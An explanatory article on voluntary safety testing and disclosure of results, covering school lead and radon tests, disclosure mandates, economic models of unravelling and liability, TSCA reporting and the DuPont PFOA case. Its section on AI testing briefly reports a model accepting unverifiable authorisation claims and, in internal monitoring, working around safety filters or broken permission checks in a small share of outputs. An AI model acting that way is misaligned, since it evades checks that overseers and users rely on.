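# Voluntary safety testing beyond legal mandates and disclosure of the results to affected parties

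## What voluntary safety testing is and whom its results affect

Voluntary safety testing is testing for a hazard when no law or regulation requires it. Examples include a school checking its classrooms for a radioactive gas without being ordered to, and a software company checking whether its product could help someone build a weapon. Once the organisation has a result, it must decide whom to tell. The affected parties are the people whose health, property or decisions depend on the hazard, such as residents, workers, customers, users and bystanders. The best-documented cases and laws are American. A test that is optional in one country or American state may be compulsory in another.

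### The school tests of 1989

In April 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a list of water coolers that contained lead or lead-lined tanks, and urged every American school to test its drinking water. A week later EPA administrator William Reilly recommended that every school also test for radon, an odourless radioactive gas that seeps into buildings from the ground and can cause lung cancer. Education Week (1989) reported that federal law required neither test.

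The evidence behind the advice was incomplete. EPA had measured radon in 3,000 rooms in 130 schools and found levels above 4 picocuries per litre of air, its threshold for recommending repairs, in 54% of the schools and 19% of the rooms. Reilly cautioned, according to Education Week's *E.P.A. Chief Urges Schools To Act on Radon Threat* (1989), that the sample was not random and that many of the schools may have been tested because someone already suspected a problem. California's health director, whose state had checked 29 schools and found no readings above that threshold, called testing every classroom there a waste of money. On lead, EPA officials said that about 10% of the water outlets tested in 15 states and the District of Columbia exceeded the agency's proposed standard.

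Testing for lead and radon was cheap, but repairs could be expensive. Education Week's *Guidance for Schools on Lead and Radon Testing* gave EPA's estimates as about $10 a classroom for radon tests and $7 to $30 for each water sample, compared with $500 to $10,000 to reduce a high radon level. Congress had authorised $30 million a year for the lead programme but appropriated none of it. "We cannot order schools to do it. We cannot pay them to do it," an official in one of EPA's western offices told Education Week.

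Asbestos inspection in schools had just gone from voluntary to compulsory. In the late 1970s, federal officials advised schools to look for asbestos. Congress made inspection compulsory in the early 1980s, but enforcement was weak and many schools did not comply. A 1986 law required schools to inspect and to deal with what they found, with fines of up to $5,000 a day for missing its deadlines.

Radon testing in schools is still voluntary at the federal level. EPA's *Radon in Schools*, last updated in September 2025, only recommends testing and reports that about 20% of schools have done any, but gives no date for that figure. *School Radon Testing Policy Toolkit 2025* (2025), from the radon industry's professional body, AARST, lists ten states that require schools to test and four that require them to fix high levels. European rules are stricter. A 2013 European Union directive makes member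 states require radon measurements in ground-floor and basement workplaces in the areas they identify as radon-prone.

### Must it test, and must it tell?

A testing mandate is a legal rule that requires an organisation to carry out a particular test. A disclosure mandate requires it to pass on information it already has, which can include the results of tests it ran voluntarily.

The 1989 lead advice is a counterexample. Education Week's *E.P.A. Urges Testing for Lead In School Water* (1989) noted that Congress had not ordered schools to test their water outlets, but had directed them to tell parent, teacher and employee organisations that the results of any lead tests were available. The U.S. Code's *Lead contamination in school drinking water* (2015) also required that a copy of the results be open to the public in the school district's offices. No matching federal duty applied to radon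 readings. A school that followed the agency's advice on both hazards, issued the same month, therefore had to announce that its lead results were available but could keep its radon results private.

All four combinations of the two mandates occur, at least approximately:

| | Must disclose the result | Need not disclose the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Must test** | US water utilities must sample schools for lead and send the results to the school and to health authorities. | A state orders schools to test their water for lead but sets no rule on publishing the results. |
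| **Need not test** | Pennsylvania schools may skip lead tests, but a school that tests must report levels above a set limit. | A school measured radon in 1989 because EPA advised it to. |

In 2004, EPA's *Controlling Lead in Drinking Water for Schools and Day Care Facilities* recorded that no federal law required sampling in schools that took their water from a public supplier. Rule revisions in 2021 and 2024 first required such sampling and made the supplier responsible for it. According to EPA's *A Community Water System's Guide for Compiling a List of Schools* (2026), utilities must submit their lists of eligible schools and child care facilities by 1 November 2027. They can leave out buildings with newer plumbing and no suspect service line. The trade magazine District Administration reported that the sampling results go to the facility, state agencies and local health departments.

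Compulsory testing with no compulsory disclosure at all is the hardest combination to find, because a regulator that orders a test usually wants to see the results. Whether anyone else sees them varies. NCEL's *Policy Update*, from an association of environmentally minded state legislators, found that states requiring school lead tests differed in how they made results public, and that only 12 states had public results at all. That count is weak evidence about the law, since a state may lack public results because it requires no tests or because nobody enforces its rule.

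Pennsylvania's rules on testing school water for lead depend on a reporting trigger, which is the finding or event, usually a stated threshold, that sets off a duty or promise to report. A school can avoid testing by discussing lead at a public meeting once a year. Until July 2026, a school that did test had to report any result above zero. Legislators then raised the trigger to five parts per billion in the last 48 hours of budget negotiations, according to WTOP News' *The Pennsylvania budget quietly relaxed a standard for lead reporting in schools* (2026). A school with a reading of four parts per billion therefore no longer has to report it.

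The state education department had wrongly told schools to report lead only above 15 parts per billion, and corrected itself in May 2026. Six school associations objected within weeks. The new reporting trigger is laxer than the old statute but stricter than the department's earlier instructions. Neither version penalizes a school that tests, finds lead and doesn't disclose it.

Disclosure can also be a condition of funding. A federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that Congress could not force states to run the school lead programme, and EPA took the decision to mean that no state had to set one up. Congress later replaced the programme, and under the current U.S. Code, a school that pays for voluntary lead tests with federal grant funds must make the results public and notify parent, teacher and employee organisations. Similarly, federal law does not require sellers of older housing to test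 for lead paint, but they must tell buyers what they know about it.

### What a test result measures

A test measures a hazard, but affected parties mostly want to know about risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. In environmental health, "hazard" also covers substances such as lead and radon.

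EPA names three main factors in a person's chance of lung cancer from radon: the radon level, the length of exposure and whether the person smokes. A detector in a classroom measures only the level. A teacher who smokes and has worked in that room for twenty years therefore faces a very different risk from a pupil who spends one hour a week there, even though the reading is the same for both.

Much of the Pennsylvania dispute was about risk, but the two sides argued over a number that measures hazard. The state's school boards association objected to treating any detectable lead as a significant exposure risk, which it thought would alarm families needlessly. David Masur, who directs the advocacy group PennEnvironment, replied that lead is unsafe at any level. These positions are less opposed than they sound, since a small dose can be harmful and still be much less harmful than a large one.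 The federal benchmarks do not settle the disagreement. EPA's health goal for lead is zero, while its 15 parts per billion "action level" measures how well a water system controls corrosion in its pipes, and EPA says that it does not mark a safe level.

The measured lead concentration also depends on how someone collects the sample. Water that has stood in the pipes overnight holds the most lead, so a small bottle filled first thing in the morning gives a higher concentration than a large one, which dilutes the first draw with fresher water. EPA estimated that 20 parts per billion in its 250-millilitre school sample corresponded to about 12 in the one-litre sample that utilities used. Pennsylvania set no sampling standard, and Chad Baer, a parent who studied the programme, told reporters that schools could run the tap before filling the bottle, which lowers the result.

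A monitoring programme differs from a test in that it repeats measurements on a schedule and fixes in advance what happens when a reading exceeds a limit. For the quick radon test of 1989, a school left a charcoal canister in place for two to seven days, preferably over a weekend when nobody would disturb it. EPA had found that radon levels were lower during class hours than at weekends, so a weekend test tended to overstate what pupils breathed. A three-month detector smoothed out some of that variation but was still a single test. The federal lead rule for water utilities, in force since 1991, is a monitoring programme. Each utility samples a fixed number of customers' taps, and if more than 10% exceed 15 parts per billion, the utility must act against corrosion, sample more often, educate the public and possibly replace lead pipes.

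An organisation that runs a one-off test decides whom to tell after it knows whether the results are bad. With a monitoring programme, the organisation or its regulator can specify in advance which results trigger reporting.

### Who can use a result

Different recipients can do quite different things with the same finding.

- A regulator can order repairs, look for the same fault elsewhere or write a new rule. Connecticut's rules, as EPA described them in 2004, sent day-care lead results to health departments, and a centre above the action level had to supply bottled water until it solved the problem. Where a regulator has a credible power to compel testing or disclosure if a voluntary scheme fails, the scheme has a regulatory backstop. Regulators can also punish, which is why some laws offer a safe harbour: legal protection for those who test or disclose under stated conditions.
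- A customer can refuse to buy, bargain over the price or demand a repair. Customers may also read a seller's silence as bad news, and if enough of them do, all but the worst-placed sellers disclose. Economists call this process unravelling.
- A worker can ask for protection or a transfer, raise the matter through a union, or tell a doctor about the exposure. School staff may spend decades in a room that each pupil leaves after a year.
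- A resident can often cut the exposure directly, by fitting a water filter or ventilating a basement. Giving people the results of tests on their own bodies, homes or workplaces has its own name, report-back.
- A user of a product can stop relying on it for the tasks it does badly, or take more care with them.
- A competitor can check its own product for the same fault. It can also use the result in its advertising.
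- A bystander never chose the product and may not know that it exists, so a notice to customers will miss them. A bystander who does hear can take precautions, complain or sue.
- The general public can press officials and legislators, and journalists and researchers can compare one organisation with another.

EPA's 1989 campaign relied almost entirely on the last of these. Arnold Fege of the National PTA, the parent-teacher association, was among those who pointed out that the recommendations assumed parents and unions would push schools to test. Edward Kealy of the National School Boards Association complained that EPA was making policy "through press releases". But school officials said in the following weeks that few parents had called about either hazard. An administrator at one of the schools in the radon study said that his district had not yet received its own results when EPA announced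 the national figures.

### How developers test AI models

The same terms apply to artificial intelligence, where the tests are of a model, a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to write text, write computer code or carry out tasks. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Several laws define the term by the computing power used in training. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do.

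Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports all three kinds of testing. Anthropic tested the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry to find out what it could do, and judged that it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to devise a new one. Anthropic also ran an automated audit of what the model tended to do, and found that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Finally, testers tried to trick the model past its safeguards, which is known as red-teaming, and found no trick of the most serious grade against Fable 5.1.

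Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also show the difference between hazard and risk. They are the same underlying model with the same capabilities, but the risk each poses depends on who has access and how well its safeguards work. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations.

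The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from an international group of government AI-testing bodies, names third-party evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers as testers alongside developers. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, and outside testers such as the research group METR added their own. The company starts testing before the model is finished, using "snapshots" taken during training, though most published results come from the final snapshots. It also keeps a version without safeguards so that testers can see how the model behaves without them. Monitoring continues once people are using the model. In its monitoring of internal use, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs covered.

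A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic's runs to more than 200 pages. Developers sometimes revise these documents after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later expanded its account of the tests' limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere. Cards also deliberately omit some details. Unlike a school's lead reading, a full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would show others how to break them, and the AAIMES Network advises evaluators to keep such details from the public.

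It is often unclear whether a developer must run a given test, because most AI risk management was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues surveyed it in early 2026, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it law. Whether the developer must share the result is a separate question, which matters to users and bystanders who cannot run the test themselves.

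## Why organisations test for hazards, or choose not to know

Some organisations test voluntarily even though they must pay for the test and may find a hazard, which can lead to repair bills, lost sales and lawsuits. Economists have explained this mainly by pointing to customers, who may suspect the worst of a seller that reveals nothing. Legal scholars have focused more on the courts, where a test result can become evidence against the organisation that paid for it.

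### How silence becomes bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described unravelling in 1981. Their argument assumes that sellers know the quality of their products and can prove it at no cost, and that buyers are aware of this. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, worked through Grossman's version while on the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission. If quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, the steps are:

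1. Nobody discloses, so buyers expect average quality and pay every seller for 0.5.
2. Sellers above 0.5 can earn more by proving their quality, so they do.
3. The remaining silent sellers average 0.25, and buyers cut what they pay for silence to match.
4. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 now disclose too. The average falls to 0.125, and the process repeats until only the very worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing.

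The process cannot stop partway, because the best seller in any silent group is better than the group's average and would earn more by disclosing.

If proof costs money, some sellers may stay silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that unravelling fails only if some seller would be worse off paying to disclose than letting buyers assume its product is the worst on the market. Results also go out of date. In the model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), sellers pay to certify their information when it is fresh and keep quiet when it is stale enough.

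A more serious problem for safety testing is that buyers often can't tell whether a silent seller has a test result. Golding allowed for this by letting some tests come back inconclusive. If a quarter of them do, his equations imply that sellers disclose only quality above one third, on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the silent sellers then have no result, and their quality averages 0.5. The other half are hiding results that average about 0.17. Buyers therefore pay a silent seller the price for the overall average, 0.33, and a seller with a result below that does better by hiding it. Even if only one test in a hundred is inconclusive, about 9% of the sellers that have results hide them.

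Unravelling also needs sceptical buyers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who then acted on what was or wasn't revealed. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback on how their decisions turned out. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, so withholding bad news was a sensible strategy. Customers get little such feedback on a hazard like radon, because cancer takes years to develop and rarely has a single obvious cause.

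*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which sellers disclosed more bad news when they had two attributes to report. The sellers expected that reporting on one attribute would make silence about the other look suspicious, but receivers became no more sceptical.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a paper on markets for AI systems, reviews studies of nutrition labels and reports that when labelling was voluntary, makers of healthier foods disclosed nutritional information, while makers of less healthy foods often did not. Sellers in other markets delayed or buried bad news, or made their products harder to compare. Sellers may also choose a test that reveals little. According to *Test Design*, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate a market in which sellers decide what information to provide.

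### Why a disclosure mandate can stop testing

In Grossman's model, sellers know their quality from the start. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) examines sellers who must first decide whether to learn their quality. It finds, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

A worked example shows why. A product is safe with probability 0.7, in which case it is worth 100 to buyers, or hazardous, in which case it is worth 40. An untested product is therefore worth 82 on average. A test costs 5, and buyers cannot see whether the seller has run one. The seller's average earnings are:

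| | Seller tests | Seller does not test |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary disclosure, buyers read silence as hazardous** | 77 | 40 |
| **Voluntary disclosure, buyers assume that nobody tests** | 89.6 | 82 |
| **Enforced disclosure mandate** | 77 | 82 |

When disclosure is voluntary, buyers who take silence as a sign of hazard pay a silent seller only 40. The seller expects to earn 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 − 5 = 77 by testing, so it tests. It publishes the result if the product is safe, so the buyers are right to suspect a seller that stays silent.

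Suppose instead that buyers assumed nobody tests and paid 82 when a seller published no result. A seller could test in secret, publish a good result and hide a bad one. It would earn 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 82 − 5 = 89.6 on average, more than the 82 it would earn without testing. Every seller would do this, so the buyers' assumption could not last.

Under an enforced disclosure mandate, a seller cannot hide a bad result. Buyers therefore know that a silent seller has not tested, and they pay it 82. A seller that tests would still earn only 77, so the seller doesn't test. American lead-paint law gives sellers of older homes a similar choice.

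The example depends on the test being cheap. If the test cost 20, secret testing would earn only 74.6, so buyers could go on assuming that nobody tests. But buyers could also go on taking silence as a sign of a hazard, in which case sellers would test and earn 62 instead of 40. Golding also found that a market with costly tests can settle at several levels of testing.

The mandate also works this way only if buyers can believe a seller that says it has not tested. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that a private auditor could not certify a firm's ignorance, because the auditor could not find out what the firm knows. The state is more likely to find out, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

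The closest laboratory test of the paradox concerns medical information. Schudy and Utikal (2012), in *Does imperfect data privacy stop people from collecting personal health data?*, paired participants in a neutrally worded game. One player, representing a patient, could take a free test to learn whether they were a good or bad risk. The other, representing an insurer, then decided whether to offer a contract. Under one rule, patients had to disclose any result. Under another, they could keep results private, and under a third, the insurer might learn results that patients tried to keep private.

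Patients were less likely to get tested only when they had to disclose their results, and insurers commonly accepted people of unknown risk under that rule. Both findings match the theory. The possibility that results might leak barely changed how many patients got tested, although the theory allowed for a drop in testing.

The prediction that a disclosure duty stops testing holds only when insurers accept untested patients. In Schudy and Utikal's model, a contract earns each side M, but a bad risk costs the insurer an extra I. If a share b of patients are bad risks, the insurer gains on average from accepting an untested patient only when M exceeds b × I. The experiment used numbers that met this condition. When bad risks are so common or expensive that insurers turn away anyone untested, patients have nothing to lose by testing, and a disclosure duty does not discourage them. A disclosure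 duty should therefore suppress product testing most where customers readily accept untested products.

Miwa's experiment in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure on Information Acquisition* produced a similar result with commercial information. Firms had less incentive to pay for information about industry demand when they had to disclose it. Rivals can exploit such information, so the result is weaker evidence about safety tests.

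### When the lost tests matter

A test benefits society only if someone acts on the result. The mandate in the worked example does no harm, because buyers pay 82 for products worth 82 on average and the seller saves the cost of the test.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers act on information about a product's harm. Each firm sells a different product and can pay to learn how much harm it causes. Buyers value the product differently, and each buys only if its value to them exceeds the price plus the expected harm. If they learn that the product is less harmful than they thought, some people buy it who would have wrongly stayed away. If they learn that it is more harmful, some people who would have lost by buying it decide not to.

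Polinsky and Shavell first suppose that firms are not liable for harm. A disclosure mandate then helps buyers learn about bad test results and judge untested products correctly. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect every silent firm of hiding bad results, so they sometimes refuse an untested product that was worth buying.

One advantage of voluntary disclosure over mandatory disclosure is that more firms test. Let π(h) be a firm's profit when buyers expect harm h. If disclosure is mandatory, the value of a test to the firm is the average of π(h) over all possible results, minus π(E[h]), its profit without a test, when buyers expect average harm. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers infer from silence a level of harm, s, that is higher than average. A test then gains the firm π(h) − π(s) if the harm is below s, and nothing if it is above, because the firm stays silent. The test is worth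 more under voluntary disclosure because the firm can hide a bad result, and because a firm without a result earns less than it would under mandatory disclosure.

Some of these extra tests show that a product is safer than buyers thought, and the firm publishes those results. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this benefit can, but need not, outweigh the harm from hidden bad results. They could not find a simple rule for when it does. Their paper therefore shows that a mandate can backfire, but gives no reason to expect that it usually will.

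A seller has more reason to test when it can itself profit from acting on the result. Suppose the seller in the worked example could repair a hazardous product for 30 and then sell it for 100. Testing would earn it 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 − 5 = 86, more than the 82 from not testing, so it would test even under a mandate. If the repair cost more than about 43, it would not test.

In 1994, Shavell analysed a case in which sellers capture the whole benefit of information. Polinsky and Shavell explain in their 2006 draft that mandatory disclosure was always the better rule in that case. In the draft's model, however, sellers share the benefit with buyers. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth only half as much to the firm as to society, so firms test too little.

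A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring the right tests as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would be best if regulators knew enough to do it, but real testing mandates leave gaps. When they wrote, US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke was toxic.

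Another argument for compulsory testing, from Golding, is that it restores some of the reward for making a better product. When buyers cannot see quality, firms have too little reason to improve it, and average quality falls below the level that is best for society. Whether society gains overall from compulsory testing depends on the cost of the tests.

### Fines and inspections

Mandates are rarely enforced as well as the one in the worked example. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of completion or face fines of up to $10,000 a day. Campaigners complained that the Food and Drug Administration rarely imposed these fines. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) cites this complaint and examines how strict enforcement should be.

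In their model, a regulator checks every product whose seller reports nothing. It detects a hazardous product with some probability and fines the seller if the seller knew of the hazard. Applying their formula to the worked example gives the smallest fine that removes the gain from hiding a bad result. If the regulator finds half of all hazardous products, buyers pay about 89 for a product on which neither the seller nor the regulator has reported a problem. A seller that hides a bad result receives 89 if the regulator misses the hazard, and 40 minus the fine if it doesn't, so the fine must be about 49. If the regulator finds only a fifth of hazardous products, the fine must be about 179.

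Either fine would make a seller that has tested report honestly, but the seller would still earn more by not testing, for the same reason as before. Dahm and colleagues show that stricter enforcement reduces both testing and the hiding of results. A larger expected fine makes testing less attractive to sellers that plan to hide bad results. Better inspections also raise buyers' confidence in any product that passes, which lets a seller that hasn't tested charge more.

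Under some conditions in the model, this second effect means that regulators need larger fines when they catch more offenders, although they would normally expect to need smaller ones. A product that passes a stricter inspection sells for more, so hiding a result becomes more valuable. Dahm and colleagues conclude that the best policy may tolerate some hiding, and that better detection can reduce welfare even when it costs nothing.

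These conclusions are theoretical and depend on how profit responds to buyers' confidence. A seller that must report honestly has a reason to pay for a test only if its expected gain from a good result exceeds its expected loss from a bad one. The repair option in the worked example creates such a gain. Dahm and colleagues cite sales patterns in the drug market as evidence that profits can respond to buyers' confidence in a way that makes testing worthwhile.

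Regulators could instead make the decision to test visible, as a clinical trial registry does by recording that a trial is taking place. In an earlier model, Dahm and colleagues found that combining a registry with a voluntary database of results produces unravelling, because a firm without a result can prove that it has none. But a registry can also discourage testing. In the worked example, a seller known not to have tested would earn 82, so it would again choose not to test.

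### How liability can reward ignorance

Compensation for harm changes the incentive to test. Polinsky and Shavell compare two standard liability rules. Under one of them, negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Firms in the model take the required care and never pay, so buyers still bear the harm. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can therefore be better, as in the case without liability.

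Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Buyers expect full compensation, so information about risk does not affect whether they buy, and compulsory disclosure makes no difference. The firm still has a reason to test, because it can use the result to estimate how much compensation it will owe and set its price accordingly. If the product is hazardous, the firm charges more and fewer people buy it. If customers could reduce the harm by using the product carefully, the firm would want to disclose the hazard, because it would then pay less compensation.

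Strict liability therefore seems to solve the testing problem only if injured people can prove what harmed them. Wagner (1997) argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that they often cannot when a disease appears decades after exposure. American courts require a plaintiff to show that the product more likely than not caused the illness, which takes scientific research. If nobody has done that research, the claim usually fails, a result Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

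Scientists cannot obtain some of the missing evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, they would need three million exposed animals and three million unexposed ones. Other evidence is missing only because nobody has paid for ordinary tests. Wagner objects that courts make plaintiffs bear the consequences of both kinds of missing evidence, although the manufacturer could have run the ordinary tests. The manufacturer knows what is in the product, often keeps the formula secret, and can use the results to change the design before sale.

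Plaintiffs can rarely rely on public research instead. Wagner reports that the US government had tested only 308 of the 594 substances its agencies had nominated for animal cancer studies, and that each study took about six to eight years.

A manufacturer that does test faces what Wagner calls a "penalty for knowledge". A bad result gives plaintiffs the evidence they lacked. Some courts protect a manufacturer whose research was "state of the art", meaning it used all the knowledge available at the time. But plaintiffs usually choose where to sue, and not every state recognises the defence. The standard is also vague. If a jury decides the testing fell slightly short, the manufacturer loses its protection and the plaintiff can still use the results.

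Shavell argued in an earlier article that strict liability leads firms to obtain the right amount of information about risk. Wagner objects that he wrongly assumed plaintiffs had other sources of evidence. Her objection also applies to his later model with Polinsky, in which every injured buyer receives compensation. Her assumption about what plaintiffs can prove is more realistic for slow-acting hazards.

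It is harder to say how much untested risk results from liability law. Wagner points out that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and takes this as confirmation that manufacturers choose ignorance. But manufacturers may also skip tests because they are expensive and, as Wagner herself describes, neither customers nor regulators insist on them. She noted in 1997 that nobody seemed to have measured how liability rules affect testing for slow-acting harms. She also acknowledges that ignorance protects manufacturers much less when an injury appears at once or a rare disease points to a single substance, because victims can prove such harms more easily.

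Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that liability rules should discourage ignorance by requiring corporations to investigate widespread harms they have deliberately avoided learning about and to disclose what they know. She builds on legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's proposal for a "knowledge remedy". Audit privileges, by contrast, reduce the legal risk of knowing about hazards by keeping some internal findings out of court.

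### When the affected parties are not customers

Unravelling works through the prices customers pay, so it may not occur when the people at risk are residents or bystanders. For example, if a factory's emissions may harm its neighbours, its customers receive the same goods whether or not the air is safe, so they have little reason to pay less if it discloses no test results. If a test costs 5 and has no effect on sales, the factory loses 5 by testing under either disclosure rule.

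The main argument for voluntary disclosure is that it encourages firms to test in the hope of publishing good news. This argument is weaker when a firm's customers do not care about the result, because a mandate to disclose would then discourage few voluntary tests. If the firm tests for some other reason, the mandate can give neighbours information they would not otherwise receive. It may still discourage testing if publication would invite lawsuits or a clean-up order.

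Firms may also resist information that other people produce. Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that when the stakes are high, those who may be causing environmental harm avoid producing incriminating evidence and spend money to discredit public research that suggests they are to blame. The models above leave out such efforts to discredit research because they rest on the assumption that nobody disputes a published result.

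The price argument is weak even among customers when several firms sell the same product. If five manufacturers make an identical chemical, buyers learn about all five from one manufacturer's test, so each manufacturer has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that each firm sells a different product partly to avoid this problem.

State schools also have little financial reason to test for radon unless they fear a lawsuit or a regulator's order, or parents and staff put pressure on them. They receive no extra revenue for safer classrooms, and families cannot easily move a child because a school has not tested. If a test finds high radon, the school would have to pay for repairs, which can cost far more than the test.

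## When an optional test creates a legal duty to disclose

Several American disclosure mandates cover voluntary tests as well as compulsory ones:

| Rule | Reporting trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e)** | Information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk | EPA | 30 days for most information | Daily fines; prison for knowing breaches |
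| **Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b)** | Information suggesting a dangerous defect, a serious risk or a broken safety rule | Consumer Product Safety Commission | 24 hours, after a short investigation | Fines up to a fixed limit; prosecution |
| **Water-discharge permits, 40 CFR 122.41** | Any extra measurement by an approved method | The authority that issued the permit | The next routine report | Daily fines; prosecution |
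| **Drinking-water reports, 40 CFR 141.153** | Any monitoring that finds radon or the parasite *Cryptosporidium* | Customers | The next regular report | Daily fines |
| **Federal lead-paint law of 1992** | Knowledge of lead paint in a home built before 1978 | Buyer or tenant | Before the contract binds them | Fines; triple damages |
| **New York indoor-air law of 2008** | A report of contaminated air from a party cleaning up a polluted site | Tenants | 15 days | Civil and criminal penalties |

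### Chemicals that may be dangerous

Since 1977, Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has required a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to "immediately" inform EPA of information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty applies even if the company is not certain of the risk, and whether or not a law required the test. The only exception is information the company knows EPA already has.

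For most findings, "immediately" means within 30 calendar days, according to EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*. Companies must report emergency contamination by telephone at once and have 90 days to report other contamination. The 30-day limit dates from EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003), which revised a 1978 policy that allowed 15 working days.

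EPA judges whether a risk is substantial by weighing how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. For the most serious effects on human health, it treats the chemical's presence on the market as enough evidence of exposure. For lesser effects, the company must report only if it also has reason to expect significant exposure. Small firms and research laboratories are not exempt.

The duty also falls on individual employees. If a company has a proper reporting procedure, an employee meets the duty by telling a designated supervisor everything relevant. The company must then tell the employee whether it passed the information to EPA. If it did not, it must also tell the employee that they have a protected right to report the information to EPA themselves. The staff who manage the company's reports remain personally liable.

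The maximum civil fine is $37,500 a day for each violation, before adjustments for inflation, and knowing or wilful violations can bring up to a year in prison. But section 8(e) does not require the company to tell the workers who handle the chemical or the people who live nearby. They may find the notice in EPA's public database if they know to look for it.

### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, also known as C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye defects in the offspring of rats given PFOA. DuPont moved women out of areas where they might be exposed and tested the blood of workers who were pregnant or had recently given birth. The tests showed that PFOA had passed from at least one worker to her baby in the womb.

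DuPont also recorded that two of seven babies born to exposed workers had eye or facial defects. Seven births are too few to establish a cause, and 3M later attributed the rat results to how its laboratory had prepared the tissue. Neither point cast doubt on the finding that the chemical could reach a foetus.

In 1984, DuPont employees collected tap water from shops near the plant. The company found PFOA in the water supplies of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio. In 1991 it set an internal guideline of one part per billion for PFOA in drinking water. Tests that year found about three times that amount in one local supply.

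DuPont did not report the blood result or the water results to EPA at the time, and it did not tell the people who drank the water. Customers in Lubeck first learned of the chemical in 2000, when their water utility sent a notice relaying DuPont's assurance that the company's guidelines protected health.

EPA learned what DuPont knew when Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a DuPont landfill, sent it company documents in 2001. He had obtained them through the farmer's lawsuit. EPA brought a complaint over the withheld results in July 2004. It brought another that December over blood tests from 12 residents, which showed far more PFOA than Americans usually had.

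In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects to settle eight counts, most of them under section 8(e). EPA called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained under a federal environmental law. DuPont did not admit liability and said it had interpreted the reporting duty differently.

The penalty was small compared with both the legal maximum and DuPont's 2005 sales, which exceeded $25 billion. At $25,000 a day, the maximum for most of the period, withholding one report for 20 years could in theory have cost the company more than $180 million.

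Private lawsuits cost DuPont much more. The settlement of a class action by residents funded a panel of independent scientists to investigate whether PFOA had made the residents ill. About 69,000 people gave blood samples or health information. By 2012 the panel had found a probable link between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

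Section 8(e) was already law when DuPont tested its workers and the local water, so the case is a poor example of a disclosure mandate that discourages testing. The mandate failed because EPA had no way of knowing the results existed until a lawsuit uncovered them.

### Defects in consumer products

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act uses nearly the same wording for household goods. It requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to report a product that breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They must also report a product that fails to meet certain voluntary safety standards on which the regulator has relied.

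The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) gives companies 24 hours to report, whether or not anyone has been hurt. A company that is truly unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, CPSC presumes the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have revealed, so a company gains little by not investigating a worrying result.

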